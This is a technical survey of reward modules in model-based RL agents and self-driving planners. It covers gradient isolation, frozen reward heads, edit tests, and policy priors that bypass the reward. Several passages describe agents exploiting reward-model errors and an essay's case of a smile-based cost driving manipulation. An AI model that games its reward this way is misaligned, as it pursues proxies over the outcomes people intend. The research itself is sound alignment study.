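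Even if the reward head is completely isolated from planner gradients, the actor can still exploit its mistakes. If the head predicts a reward of 5 in an imagined state where the real reward is 0, the actor learns to go there. An agent that keeps acting in the environment will probably reach the real state, receive 0, and correct the head. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct the head this way.

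### The cost of removing reward gradients

Several experiments also block the gradient from the reward head to the encoder, so that even the loss on observed rewards cannot shape the latent state. This stops gradients leaving the reward head rather than planner gradients entering it, but it shows how much performance an agent loses when it learns its representation without reward.

Hafner and colleagues tested this with a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. The first score in the table is the median relative to a professional player. The second is the mean relative to the human world record, with each game's score capped at 1.

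| Version | Median, player = 1 | Capped mean, record = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamerV2 | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradients in the representation | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| No image gradients in the representation | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Without reward gradients, scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed within 5% on 18. Without image gradients, they fell on 51 games. The uncapped mean relative to the professional player did drop from 11.33 to 6.18 without reward gradients, but a few games with extreme scores dominate that mean, and Hafner and colleagues advise against relying on it. They suggest that states not shaped by past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

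DreamerV3 gave a similar result on 14 varied tasks. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients, and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. The earlier preprint by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reports that reward and value gradients further improve performance on some tasks.

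Blocking gradients seems to do more harm when there is no decoder. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replaced Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a loss for predicting the encoder's features of the next observation. They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, using a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
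| No gradients from the reward head | 12.7% |
| No feature-prediction loss | 3.2% |

The original DreamerV3 scored 14.5%. Reward gradients evidently helped Dreamer-CDP, but the version without feature prediction learned very little even though it still had them. Observed rewards alone were a poor basis for learning a representation in this game, where most achievements are rare.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) measured the effect on image quality instead. It trained a reproduction of Dreamer 4 for 30,000 more steps, once with reward gradients entering the transition model and once without a reward loss. Averaged over 200 tasks, the reconstruction score was 35.68 decibels with reward gradients and 35.67 without. Reward training did no visible damage, but image quality is a crude measure here because a model could lose a small, important object and still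 reconstruct the screen almost perfectly. The ball in Video Pinball, for example, occupies a single pixel, which Hafner and colleagues suspect is why DreamerV2 did badly on that game.

All of these comparisons measure scores or images rather than the accuracy of the reward head. They suggest that agents with a decoder perform almost as well when their representation is independent of reward, but they don't establish that the reward head becomes more accurate.

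### Dreamer 4: freezing the world model too

Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft from recorded human play, without acting in the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, divide its training into three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video, using recorded actions where available.
2. The model gains a policy head and a reward head, which learn from the recorded actions and rewards. Video prediction continues, so that the model keeps its earlier abilities.
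3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Only the policy head and a new value head change.

The reward head can influence the shared network in the second phase, when the head is trained to predict observed rewards. In the third phase, the designers freeze both the head and the network that computes its input, so neither the head's weights nor the layout of the latent states can shift. They note that training the whole network in this phase brings small benefits but takes more compute, and that the losses on video, rewards and the earlier policy must then continue "to preserve their functions". Keeping the reward loss is also the remedy for the swapped latent vectors, although the paper reports no experiment without that loss.

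Another barrier restricts the forward computation. The reward and policy heads take their input from agent tokens, vectors that also carry the current task. Information flows from the rest of the network into these tokens but not back, so the task can't directly affect what the model predicts will happen. Without this barrier, the model might learn that an agent tasked with finding iron tends to find it, regardless of its actions.

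Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. Training inside the world model worked better than imitation alone, especially for the harder items, so a frozen reward head can support useful learning.

The actor can still exploit errors, with no new experience to correct them. The designers limit this by penalising the policy for moving far from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. They also train the video predictions only on uniformly sampled recordings, leaving out the extra sample of successful ones because it could make the model too optimistic. But when people played inside the world model, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. If an imagined stone turned into an iron ingot, even a perfectly accurate reward head would give a reward for an ingot that the player never obtained.

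### Joint training in TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train the reward head together with the value head and latent dynamics. TD-MPC2 is an agent for continuous control, and Hafner and colleagues describe it as combining a policy network with classical planning. It has no decoder. Leaving out the weights on its terms, the model's loss over a short recorded sequence is

$$\sum_t \lambda^t \Big[\, \big\|z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(h(o_{t+1}))\big\|^2 + \ell(\hat r_t, r_t) + \ell(\hat q_t, q_t) \Big]$$

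where $z_{t+1}$ is the predicted latent state, $h(o_{t+1})$ is the encoding of the real next observation, and $\ell$ compares the predicted reward and value with their targets. The factor $\lambda$, below 1, reduces the weight of later steps.

At each real step, the planner samples many action sequences, scores them by predicted rewards plus a final value, and refines the best ones. No gradient passes through this search, so the reward head's weights are trained only on observed rewards, much as in MuZero. The value loss also changes the encoder and the dynamics.

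Adding Dreamer's barriers to TD-MPC2 would be riskier. If neither rewards nor values could shape the encoder, only the consistency term would train it, and an encoder that gave every observation the same latent state would satisfy that term perfectly. The reward head would then have no information to distinguish one state from another. Dreamer-CDP shows that an agent can learn a usable representation with neither a decoder nor reward gradients, but this required a careful choice of prediction loss and learning rates.

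### Isolated modules still need the right data

Glasmachers (2017) argues in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that end-to-end training does not ensure that each module in a network learns the role its designers intended. In one experiment, he stacked identical small modules, each of which only had to reproduce its input. Each added module multiplied training time by roughly ten.

His planning experiment is more relevant to reward modules. A robot on a small grid has to choose five actions in advance. The goal gives 10 points per step, a pit takes away 10, and a laser or a turn spent waiting takes away 1. The agent has an action selector and a forward model, which predicts the next state and reward. Before each episode, a gradient from the predicted total reward updates the selector. After the episode, the forward model is trained on the observed states and rewards.

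When Glasmachers trained both modules in this alternating way, the agent learned to reach the goal in only 47 of 100 runs. In the others, it settled on turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. Each module learned without difficulty if the other was already correct, and the forward model also did so if the actions were random. The problem was tiny, with 24 reachable states and 25 successful plans out of 1,024.

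In Glasmachers's experiment, the reward predictor learns only from observed rewards, never from the planner's gradient. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness of an isolated module, although Glasmachers presents it as a failure of end-to-end learning. If the agent stops moving forward before it reaches the goal, the predictor receives no example of the goal's reward, and nothing directs the selector toward the goal.

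Glasmachers's solution was to train the forward model on random actions until it converged, and only then train the selector. This worked on a small grid, but he acknowledges that random exploration is often inefficient. Adding more pits would make even this grid difficult, because a random agent would usually die before reaching the goal.

### Evidence from concept bottleneck models

Research on image classifiers has compared the same training choices more directly. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compares three ways of training such models. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of a concept predictor that was trained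 beforehand and then frozen. In joint training, both parts learn together from a weighted sum of a concept loss and a label loss, much as TreeQN combines its reward loss with its Q-value loss.

On a task with 200 bird species, label error was about 24% with independent and sequential training, about 20% with joint training, and between 17% and 18% for an ordinary network without concept training. Concept error was roughly 3% with all three methods. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the choice of method made little difference to the final error.

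Koh and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with true ones at test time, which resembles an edit test. These corrections helped independently trained models most, because their label predictors had been trained on true concepts. So models with similar accuracy on the supervised quantity did not respond equally well to edits.

Later work explains part of the difference. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that a concept's predicted probability can carry information about the image that the concept's name doesn't cover. A model might output 0.91 for one kind of red wing and 0.97 for another, and the label predictor can learn to use that gap. This leakage also occurs in sequential training, even though no gradient from the label loss reaches the concept predictor.

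A planner that only adds up rewards cannot learn such a code, so sequential leakage is less of a threat to a reward head. But under joint training, small reward errors can accumulate. Suppose a reward head outputs 0.01 instead of 0 at each of 100 steps along a favoured route. The squared errors sum to only 0.01, but the undiscounted return rises by 1, which could be as much as the task's entire reward. The reward loss can therefore be very low even when the bias is large enough to determine which route the agent chooses.

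Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the concepts strictly yes or no and gave the model a separate channel for other useful information. Almudévar and colleagues (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that training a component to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things, so they penalize information beyond the concept. These methods suggest ways to train a reward module. If a task's only rewards are 0 and 1, rounding the output to those values would remove the small biases, though it wouldn't help if the latent state represented the wrong situation. A separate output could hold planning corrections, as the bonus did in the Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues.

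### Gradient routing

An ordinary stop-gradient treats all training examples alike. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let designers choose which parts of a network each example can change. In its simplest form, the method replaces an internal vector $z$ with

$$m \odot z + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{sg}(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $m$ is a mask that depends on the training example. The result always equals $z$, so the forward computation doesn't change. In the backward computation, a mask entry of 1 lets the gradient through and an entry of 0 blocks it.

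Cloud and colleagues first applied gradient routing to a network that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. They routed gradients from digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed vector and gradients from digits 5 to 9 to the other. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct digits 5 to 9 but not the others. In language models, they routed gradients from selected text to chosen parts of the network. Removing those parts weakened the corresponding ability. In a small reinforcement learning task, they used separate modules for reaching a desired and an undesired target. When only some episodes were labelled, routing worked better than training on the labelled episodes alone.

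None of these experiments included a learned planner with a reward head. One possible application would be to reserve a block of the latent state for the reward head and allow only the loss on observed rewards to change it. This would protect the head better than freezing it, unless the block shared encoder layers with the rest of the agent, because the value loss could then change the block's contents through those layers. Separate encoders would prevent this, but the reward head would then not benefit from what the rest of the agent learns.

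### LeCun's unchangeable cost module

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) makes isolation part of the design of a whole agent. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the agent looks for actions with a low total cost:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s)$$

The intrinsic cost (IC) is hard-wired and corresponds to basic drives such as avoiding pain. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the agent can account for consequences beyond its planning horizon. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting towards bad ends.

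This would stop the planner from changing the cost function, but the cost function still depends on a learned representation. If training changes how the perception module or the world model represents an injured person, the fixed cost function can start to give the wrong cost, as the frozen reward head can. The critic's estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, even if the intrinsic cost is right, and they may account for much of the difference between plans when planning stops after a few steps.

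In a 2023 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem, because an unchangeable cost is useful only if someone can first write the right one. LeCun suggests hard-wired drives that would make an agent sociable and considerate. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to code them so that the agent cares about people rather than about some signal that usually accompanies their welfare. For example, a cost based on recognising smiles could lead the agent to make people smile by any available means.

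LeCun has answered such worries mostly in general terms. He expects engineers to improve objectives and guardrails step by step, as they did to make jet engines reliable. That is a reasonable approach to failures that appear in testing and do little harm. But if an agent keeps learning, its cost function may start receiving inputs that differ from those it was tested on, so engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever the perception module or world model changed.

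## Learned cost functions in planners for self-driving cars

Self-driving is the main applied field in which engineers build jointly trained planners with a named reward module, usually called a cost function. They often cite interpretability as a reason for including one. But recordings of human driving contain no rewards, so designers can't ground the cost in observed rewards as they would a reward head. They usually train the forecasts of other road users directly on what those road users did, while the cost's training signal comes mainly from the final plan.

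Four planners differ in how much of the cost function they learn. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) mostly keeps a hand-written cost fixed and trains the forecasting model by passing gradients through it. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (DIPP; Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) learns the weights on hand-written terms. *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) adds learned terms to the hand-written ones. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses a network to output the whole cost.

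| Planner | Fixed by hand | Learned | Loss that trains the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffStack | Five terms and the collision weight | The other four weights, in one experiment | Squared distance from the human's path |
| DIPP | Nine terms and two safety weights | Seven weights, the same in every scene | Distance from the human's path, plus the planner's own cost |
| DTPP | Five features | Five more features and all ten weights, which vary by scene | Cross-entropy on the candidate closest to the human's path |
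| Neural Motion Planner | Upper and lower limits | A cost for every position and time | Margin between the human's path and sampled paths |

### Learned weights on hand-written terms

DIPP forecasts the paths of the ten nearest road users and proposes an initial plan for the car. An optimiser then adjusts the car's acceleration and steering over the next five seconds to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \|\omega_i c_i\|^2$$

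Each $c_i$ has a hand-written definition, such as the car's speed minus the speed limit, its distance from the centre of the lane, or its jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes). Training can change a weight $\omega_i$ but not the quantity it multiplies.

The training loss has four parts. Two train the forecasts and their probabilities, one compares the plan with the human's path, and one is the planning cost itself. The last two send gradients through the optimiser to the weights and the forecasts.

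Each term has a unit, so the ratio of two weights gives the trade-off between two quantities. The learned weights are 0.055 for speed and 0.29 for acceleration, so accelerating at 1 m/s² is penalized as much as driving 5.3 m/s below the limit. An engineer can check whether that is sensible. If a free network outputs 40 for one position and 60 for another, the difference has no unit and need not correspond to any particular quantity. It could reflect a likely collision in one place and a habit of human drivers in another.

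| Term | Hand-tuned weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Steering rate | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Position in lane | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Direction in lane | 5 | 3.23 |
| Red lights and safe distance | 10 each | 10 each (fixed) |

Huang and colleagues say these weights are generally reasonable but "may not reflect their actual weights in human driving". The weights also balance terms of different sizes to help the optimiser, so they are unsuitable for other planners.

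The training set-up also calls for caution, because the loss includes the planning cost, which falls whenever a weight shrinks, regardless of what the human did. This pushes every learned weight towards zero. The planning cost is multiplied by only 0.001 in the loss, but it may help to explain why five of the seven learned weights are below the hand-tuned ones. The safety weight stayed at 10, but because the speed weight is lower, a given shortfall in safe distance now counts 3.3 times as much relative to a given speed error.

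The optimiser also takes only two steps per plan in training, and up to 50 in testing. If the cost were exactly quadratic, two steps would cover 64% of the way from the initial plan to the lowest-cost plan. The weights may therefore be partly tuned to unfinished plans, much as QMDP-net's rewards can be tuned to a particular number of sweeps. Taking a third step per plan in training slightly improved the plans, but the paper doesn't show whether it changed the weights.

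The jointly trained planner did slightly better than one with separately trained forecasts. In open-loop tests, which compare plans with the human's path without carrying them out, its error after five seconds was 3.34 m, compared with 3.47 m for the other planner. In closed-loop tests, where the car follows its own plans in a simulator, it collided in 5 of 100 scenes and the other planner in 7, a difference too small to mean much. The other planner also used a cost specified in advance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the forecasts jointly.

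The learned weights themselves made a larger difference. The failure rate was 5% with them and 13% with the hand-tuned weights. The forecast error was 0.740 m in both versions, which suggests that the experimenters kept the same forecasts and changed only the weights. If so, they came close to editing the cost directly, but they measured how well the car drove, not whether its behaviour changed as the new weights would imply.

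### How weights and forecasts absorb each other's errors

Even with fixed terms, a learned weight can make up for a wrong forecast. Suppose a car approaches a queue. One cost term pulls it towards a point 20 m ahead, and another pulls it towards a point 10 m ahead, a safe distance behind the last car. If both terms are squared distances and the safety term counts $k$ times as much, the car stops at

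$$x = \frac{20 + 10k}{1+k}$$

A human driver stops at 12 m, so the right value is $k = 4$. Suppose the forecast places the queue 1 m too far away, which moves the safe point to 11 m. To reproduce the human's stop, training has to raise $k$ to 8. If the designers have fixed the safety weight, halving the progress weight has the same effect. Both terms still measure distance, but their weights no longer match the human's trade-off. If an engineer later corrects the forecast, the car will stop at 11.1 m, almost a metre too early.

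Training can also compensate through the forecasts. In one DIPP example, the jointly trained network predicted that a cyclist might move in front of the car. The cyclist did not, but the forecast made the car slow down, as the human driver had. Huang and colleagues compare such forecasts to a driver's beliefs. Even if the safety term's definition and weight were fixed, training could still make the planner more cautious by changing the cyclist's predicted path, and an engineer who read only the cost function would not notice the problem.

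DiffStack tested this kind of compensation deliberately. Its cost function penalises closeness to other road users, distance from the goal, two kinds of lane deviation and control effort. A planner picks the candidate path with the lowest cost, and a controller refines it using the method from *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*. The loss is a weighted sum of losses on the forecast, the choice of candidate and the final path.

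In their main experiments, Karkus and colleagues define the loss on the final path as the path's cost, calculated using what the other vehicles actually did. They keep the cost weights fixed in this setting. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking the weights without improving the driving.

One experiment imitated a mistake in connecting two modules by adding a 1 m offset to all the positions used to train the forecasting module. When the modules were trained separately, the car drove worse than one that ignored the other vehicle. When the forecasting module was also trained with gradients from the planner and controller, its error fell from 3.64 m to 2.01 m and the cost returned to the level of the system without the offset. The fixed cost function helped to correct the forecasts in this case. If its weights had also been trained, they could have absorbed part of the offset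 instead.

Joint training also helped without the offset. The table gives costs in hundredths, relative to a planner that ignores the other vehicle, and lower is better.

| Forecasts | Open-loop cost | Closed-loop cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained | −1.61 | +0.87 |
| Jointly trained | −1.86 | −4.37 |
| True future paths | −2.25 | −6.30 |

In closed loop, the collision part of the cost was almost identical with joint and separate training. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless swerves. The evaluation uses the same hand-written cost as the planner, so it can't show whether that cost describes driving well.

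In a separate experiment, Karkus and colleagues used the loss on distance from the human's path to train the cost weights. The mean squared error of the plans fell from 0.38 to 0.32 m². The weight on the goal rose from 0.50 to 0.68, the weight on control effort fell from 1.00 to 0.63, and the weights on both lane terms rose slightly. Across five training runs, the standard errors of the weights were at most 0.01. Freezing the forecasts gave similar results.

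The close agreement between runs suggests that a cost with a few fixed terms drifts far less than an unconstrained network. But the runs could also agree because they all started from the same hand-tuned weights, or because a consistent forecasting error shifted the weights in the same direction each time. Freezing the forecasts would not remove an error they already contained.

### Adding features without names

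DTPP builds a tree of candidate plans and predicts how other road users would respond to each one. Its cost is a weighted sum of ten features. Four describe the car's own motion, one is a hand-written measure of closeness to other road users, and a network computes the remaining five from their relative positions, headings and speeds.

Training turns the costs into probabilities for the candidates:

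$$P(s_m) = \frac{e^{-c(s_m)}}{\sum_n e^{-c(s_n)}}$$

The cost loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the candidate that matches the human's path. Its gradient reaches the learned features, all ten weights and the forecasts. A second loss trains the forecasts on what the other road users did.

The five learned features have an arbitrary scale and sign, like the reward map in a value iteration network. They also make the named features harder to interpret. The closeness feature and the learned ones both receive information about distance, so a learned feature could strengthen the collision penalty or partly cancel it. Measuring how the total cost responds to a nearby cyclist would require varying the cyclist's position and recomputing the total. Because the weights depend on the scene, that response could differ from one street to the next.

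Huang and colleagues tested DTPP in 200 closed-loop scenarios from nuPlan, a large dataset of real driving with its own simulator. They scored its driving from 0 to 1 on a combination of safety, efficiency and comfort.

| Planner | Others follow recordings | Others react |
|---|---|---|
| Tree planner without a learned cost | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| Cost and forecasts trained separately | 0.794 | 0.819 |
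| DTPP, trained jointly | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| DTPP without the five learned features | 0.793 | 0.797 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 0.906 | 0.915 |

Joint training clearly improved performance, but most of the improvement disappeared without the unnamed features. A designer who wanted a readable cost would therefore have to give up a good deal of performance, at least with this set of hand-written features. PDM, which does not learn a cost, scored slightly higher than DTPP, but Huang and colleagues point out that PDM's designers had optimised it heavily for the nuPlan score.

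The learned features also made the forecasts look less accurate. The final position error at three seconds was 0.683 m with them and 0.585 m without. The forecasts may have fit the data less closely because they were adapted to the cost. But the measure uses only the branch the planner selects, so the two versions may have been forecasting different situations. The paper gives no values for the learned weights or features.

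### A cost for every position

The Neural Motion Planner takes laser scans and a detailed map as input. Its reward module outputs a cost volume, which assigns a cost to each position around the car at each time step over the next three seconds. The planner samples many drivable paths, adds up the costs at the positions along each one, and picks the path with the lowest total.

No data specify what any of these costs should be. For each recorded scene, the planning loss is

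$$\max_i \sum_t \big[\hat c^t - c_i^t + d_i^t + \gamma_i^t\big]_+$$

where $\hat c^t$ is the cost at the human's position at time $t$, $c_i^t$ is the cost on sampled path $i$, and $d_i^t$ is the distance between them. The extra margin $\gamma_i^t$ applies when the sampled path breaks a traffic rule or hits another vehicle, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. The gradient lowers costs where the human drove and raises them along the sampled path that violates the margin most.

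Adding the same number to every cost at one time step changes neither this loss nor the planner's choice. Zeng and colleagues clip the costs to between −1,000 and 1,000 to prevent arbitrary shifts, but this limits the shift without fixing its value. The size of the difference between two costs is also partly arbitrary. A legal position 3 m from the human's must have a cost at least 3 higher, but a difference of 300 satisfies the loss just as well. A cost 100 times higher than another therefore does not necessarily mean that the position is 100 times worse.

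The results are all open-loop. 0.78% of the planned paths would have led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 2.21% when the same sampler used a hand-written cost, but that cost had only three values: 0 on roads the car could take, 255 on detected vehicles and 100 elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues did not compare joint training with separate training of the same cost volume.

In an ablation, removing the hand-written penalty $\gamma$ raised the collision rate from 0.78% to 1.40%. Also removing the loss on detecting and forecasting vehicles raised it only to 1.42%. So the reduction in collisions came almost entirely from the penalty's explicit information about which paths break the rules. This information works a little like reward grounding, although it sets only a minimum difference between costs.

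To evaluate interpretability, the paper measures the accuracy of the network's detections and forecasts but only shows pictures of the cost. In these pictures, low-cost regions follow lanes, avoid other vehicles and sometimes allow more than one route. The detections don't explain the cost, because the network computes the two in separate branches from shared features. A vehicle can be detected correctly and still have no effect on the cost volume.

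### Inspecting the reward of a black-box planner

A related failure occurred in a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied a planner that had learned from 80 hours of human driving. Its last layer gives each candidate path a reward for resembling human driving, and the planner picks the path with the highest reward. The researchers replaced this layer with a classifier for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new reward layer that receives only the classifier's output. They froze the rest of the network and trained the new layers to recognise the concepts and copy the old planner's choices. In simulation, the new network, CW-Net, drove almost exactly as well as the original.

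On a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, which the safety driver blamed for the stops. The active concept was "approaching stopped vehicle", though no such vehicle was there, and the car still stopped after the team removed the cone. In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist each time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the person.

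The cyclist test is strong evidence that safe behaviour can hide a serious gap in a planner's reward. The explanations need more caution. On held-out data, the concept classifier had a precision of 23%, so most of the concepts it reported were absent. The new reward depends only on the concept outputs, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. But those outputs are probabilities, so they may also carry other information, as in other concept bottleneck models. The new reward layer also copies the old one's choices but may compute them differently, and the tests changed the scene without changing the reward.

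### Comparing rewards with driving scores

Researchers can also compare a driving reward with the score they use to judge driving, though there is no single correct score. According to *CaRL* (2025), the nuPlan score weights progress along the route, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort 5:5:4:2, and combines them with penalties. *CaRL* includes a second agent with a reward adjusted to these proportions, but recommends that reward only for maximising the nuPlan score.

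Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, in *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, built a differentiable copy of the nuPlan score that reproduces it exactly, and they offer it as a tool for checking whether a reward agrees with the score. They found that exactness makes the copy less useful for training when a safety score is either 0 or 1. A plan that overlaps another car gets a collision score of 0 whether the overlap is 10 cm or 1 m, so the gradient gives no direction for reducing it. A smooth approximation gives a direction but can disagree with the real score, so they combine a smooth score with a penalty derived from the exact one.

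*Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback* (ICML 2026 workshop), *PlannerRFT* and *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) use rewards to fine-tune a planner rather than giving it a cost to use while driving. The planners are diffusion models, which produce a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. *PlannerRFT* leaves the planner's procedure for computing plans unchanged. *To Route or to Adapt?* sends gradients from a differentiable reward back into the planner, using fixed reward weights for each driving domain.

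A fixed, hand-written reward can't drift during training, but changing it afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the planner. *Drive As You Like* (2025) fine-tuned a planner to produce different driving styles. The base planner averaged 10.6 m/s, the aggressive version 12.5 m/s and the conservative version 9.6 m/s. These differences show that training can redirect a planner, but they don't show that a person could redirect it by editing a cost.

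None of these papers reports an edit test of a learned cost.

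## Parts of the agent that act without consulting the reward module

The car that Kenny and colleagues tested stopped for a cyclist because a separate rule-based system overrode its planner. Many learned agents have a similar bypass inside the network. Another component may choose the action even if the reward module is accurate and the planner uses it correctly, and editing the reward then changes the agent's behavior less than the person making the edit expects.

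| What chooses the action | What an edit changes at once | What changes only after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A policy layer that reads the planner's values and the observation | The planner's values | Whatever the layer does in direct response to the observation |
| A search guided by a policy prior | The estimated returns of the moves the search tries | The prior and the value head, which decide where the search looks |
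| An actor trained in imagination | Predicted rewards, but no actions | All behaviour |

### A policy layer that also reads the observation

In the value iteration network for grids, the final layer receives only the ten Q-values at the agent's cell. Tamar and colleagues' more general design adds the planner's values as extra inputs to an ordinary reactive policy, which still receives the observation directly.

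Sometimes the agent needs that direct view. In one experiment, it applies forces to move a particle with mass past obstacles. The planner works on a coarse 16 × 16 grid of positions, so the final layer has to get the particle's velocity another way. On new maps, the particle stopped an average of 0.35 units from the target, compared with 0.59 for a network without a planner.

A small calculation shows how such a layer can learn to ignore its planner. In the A–B–G task, the Q-values in A are 0.9 for moving right and 0.81 for staying. Let the layer's preference for "right" be

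$$0.09\,u + b$$

where $u$ is the weight on the difference between the Q-values and $b$ comes straight from the observation. Suppose that both start at zero, the planner stays fixed, and the expert always moves right in A. The gradient for $b$ is about 11 times the gradient for $u$, so if both learn at the same rate, $u$ is always $0.09\,b$. However long training lasts, the planner supplies less than 1% of the preference.

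Now suppose someone edits the reward so that each step in A gives a reward of 0.2. Staying forever has a value of 2 and moving right has a value of 0.9, so the planner correctly values staying 1.1 higher. The layer's preference for "right" becomes $-1.1 \times 0.09\,b + b$, or about $0.9\,b$, which is still positive, so the agent moves right.

Training on many different maps makes a fixed habit like this less useful, because the expert's move then depends on the layout. But a planner can still be nearly redundant. In the Wikipedia task, the policy reads the current page and the query directly, and also receives values from a planner that covers less than 3% of the site. Tamar and colleagues counted a query as successful if the correct link was always among the policy's top four choices. Starting from the root page, the network with the planner succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the one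 without it on 1,025. From random pages, where an agent may first have to go back up the tree of categories, they succeeded on 346 and 304 of 4,000. On the first task, the trained policy could have made no use of the planner's values and still succeeded almost as often, though the near tie doesn't prove that this happened.

Retraining on demonstrations of the new task would correct the actions, but it might do so by changing only the direct connection. If the reward module is also trained, retraining could overwrite the edit, because the loss depends only on the actions.

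### A policy prior that already knows the move

MuZero chooses every action through a search that adds up predicted rewards, but the policy prior determines which moves the search examines. He and colleagues found that this keeps the search near familiar actions. It also limits how much a change in the reward can affect the agent's actions.

Take a state with two moves, to which the prior gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. An edit has just made the favoured move worthless and the other one valuable. Suppose the first simulation takes the favoured move, and the search counts an untried move's value as 0. After $N$ simulations of the favoured move, MuZero's selection rule gives the two moves scores of

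$$c \cdot 0.99\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c \cdot 0.01\,\sqrt N$$

The second score is higher only when $1+N$ exceeds 99. A search with 50 simulations, the usual number in Atari, therefore never tries the better move and never uses the reward module to evaluate it. If the prior had been 0.9 and 0.1, the search would have tried that move after about nine simulations and received the new reward immediately.

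If the designers retrain the agent after editing the reward module, new searches give the prior new training targets, and random noise added to the prior at the root makes the search try moves to which the prior gives low probability. But the reward loss also trains the module to match the recorded rewards, so retraining will gradually undo the edit unless the designers change those recordings as well.

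### How much search adds to MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero depends on its search. The study used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go, and three control tasks with simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid).

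MuZero uses search for three purposes. Search chooses actions during training, which determines the data the agent learns from; it computes the targets for the policy prior; and it chooses actions at evaluation. Variants of the agent were trained to separate these purposes, and those without search at evaluation drew their actions from the prior. The scores below put an untrained network at 0% and full MuZero at 100%.

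| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead for targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Computing targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions at evaluation | 100% |

Search during training added about 44 points, while search at evaluation added about 10. In a separate test on seven of the tasks, switching off search in fully trained agents lowered their scores by 7.4 points. So on most tasks a trained MuZero agent can play nearly as well without predicting any rewards. Predicted rewards shaped the prior during training, and that effect remains whatever later happens to the reward module.

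Two environments fell far below the median. Without search at evaluation, the score fell to 32.6% on Acrobot and 55.5% on Go, where the share of games won against a strong amateur-level program dropped from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban the agent still solved 85% of levels, compared with 97% with search, and in Hero there was no loss. He and colleagues also found that planning clearly outperformed the prior throughout training in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. They suggest that the prior in the earlier study may already have been close to optimal, which would leave search little to improve.

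These differences in score don't show how often the search overruled the prior, because a single changed move can decide a game of Go. Hamrick and colleagues also didn't change the reward, and the prior would be most out of date after such a change.

Their closest test changed the maze instead of the reward. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and evaluated them on mazes of a different type. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance fell sharply. With the real game as the model, more search raised the score, but it stayed well below what training on the new mazes would have given. If search can't make up for a prior and a value head trained on the wrong mazes, it may not make up for ones trained on the wrong reward either.

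### An actor that never reads the reward

Dreamer uses its reward head only to train the actor, so once the actor is running, editing or deleting the head would not change the actor's actions. An edit would still immediately change the predicted returns of the actor's imagined paths, so a person who watched only those numbers might think that the edit had worked.

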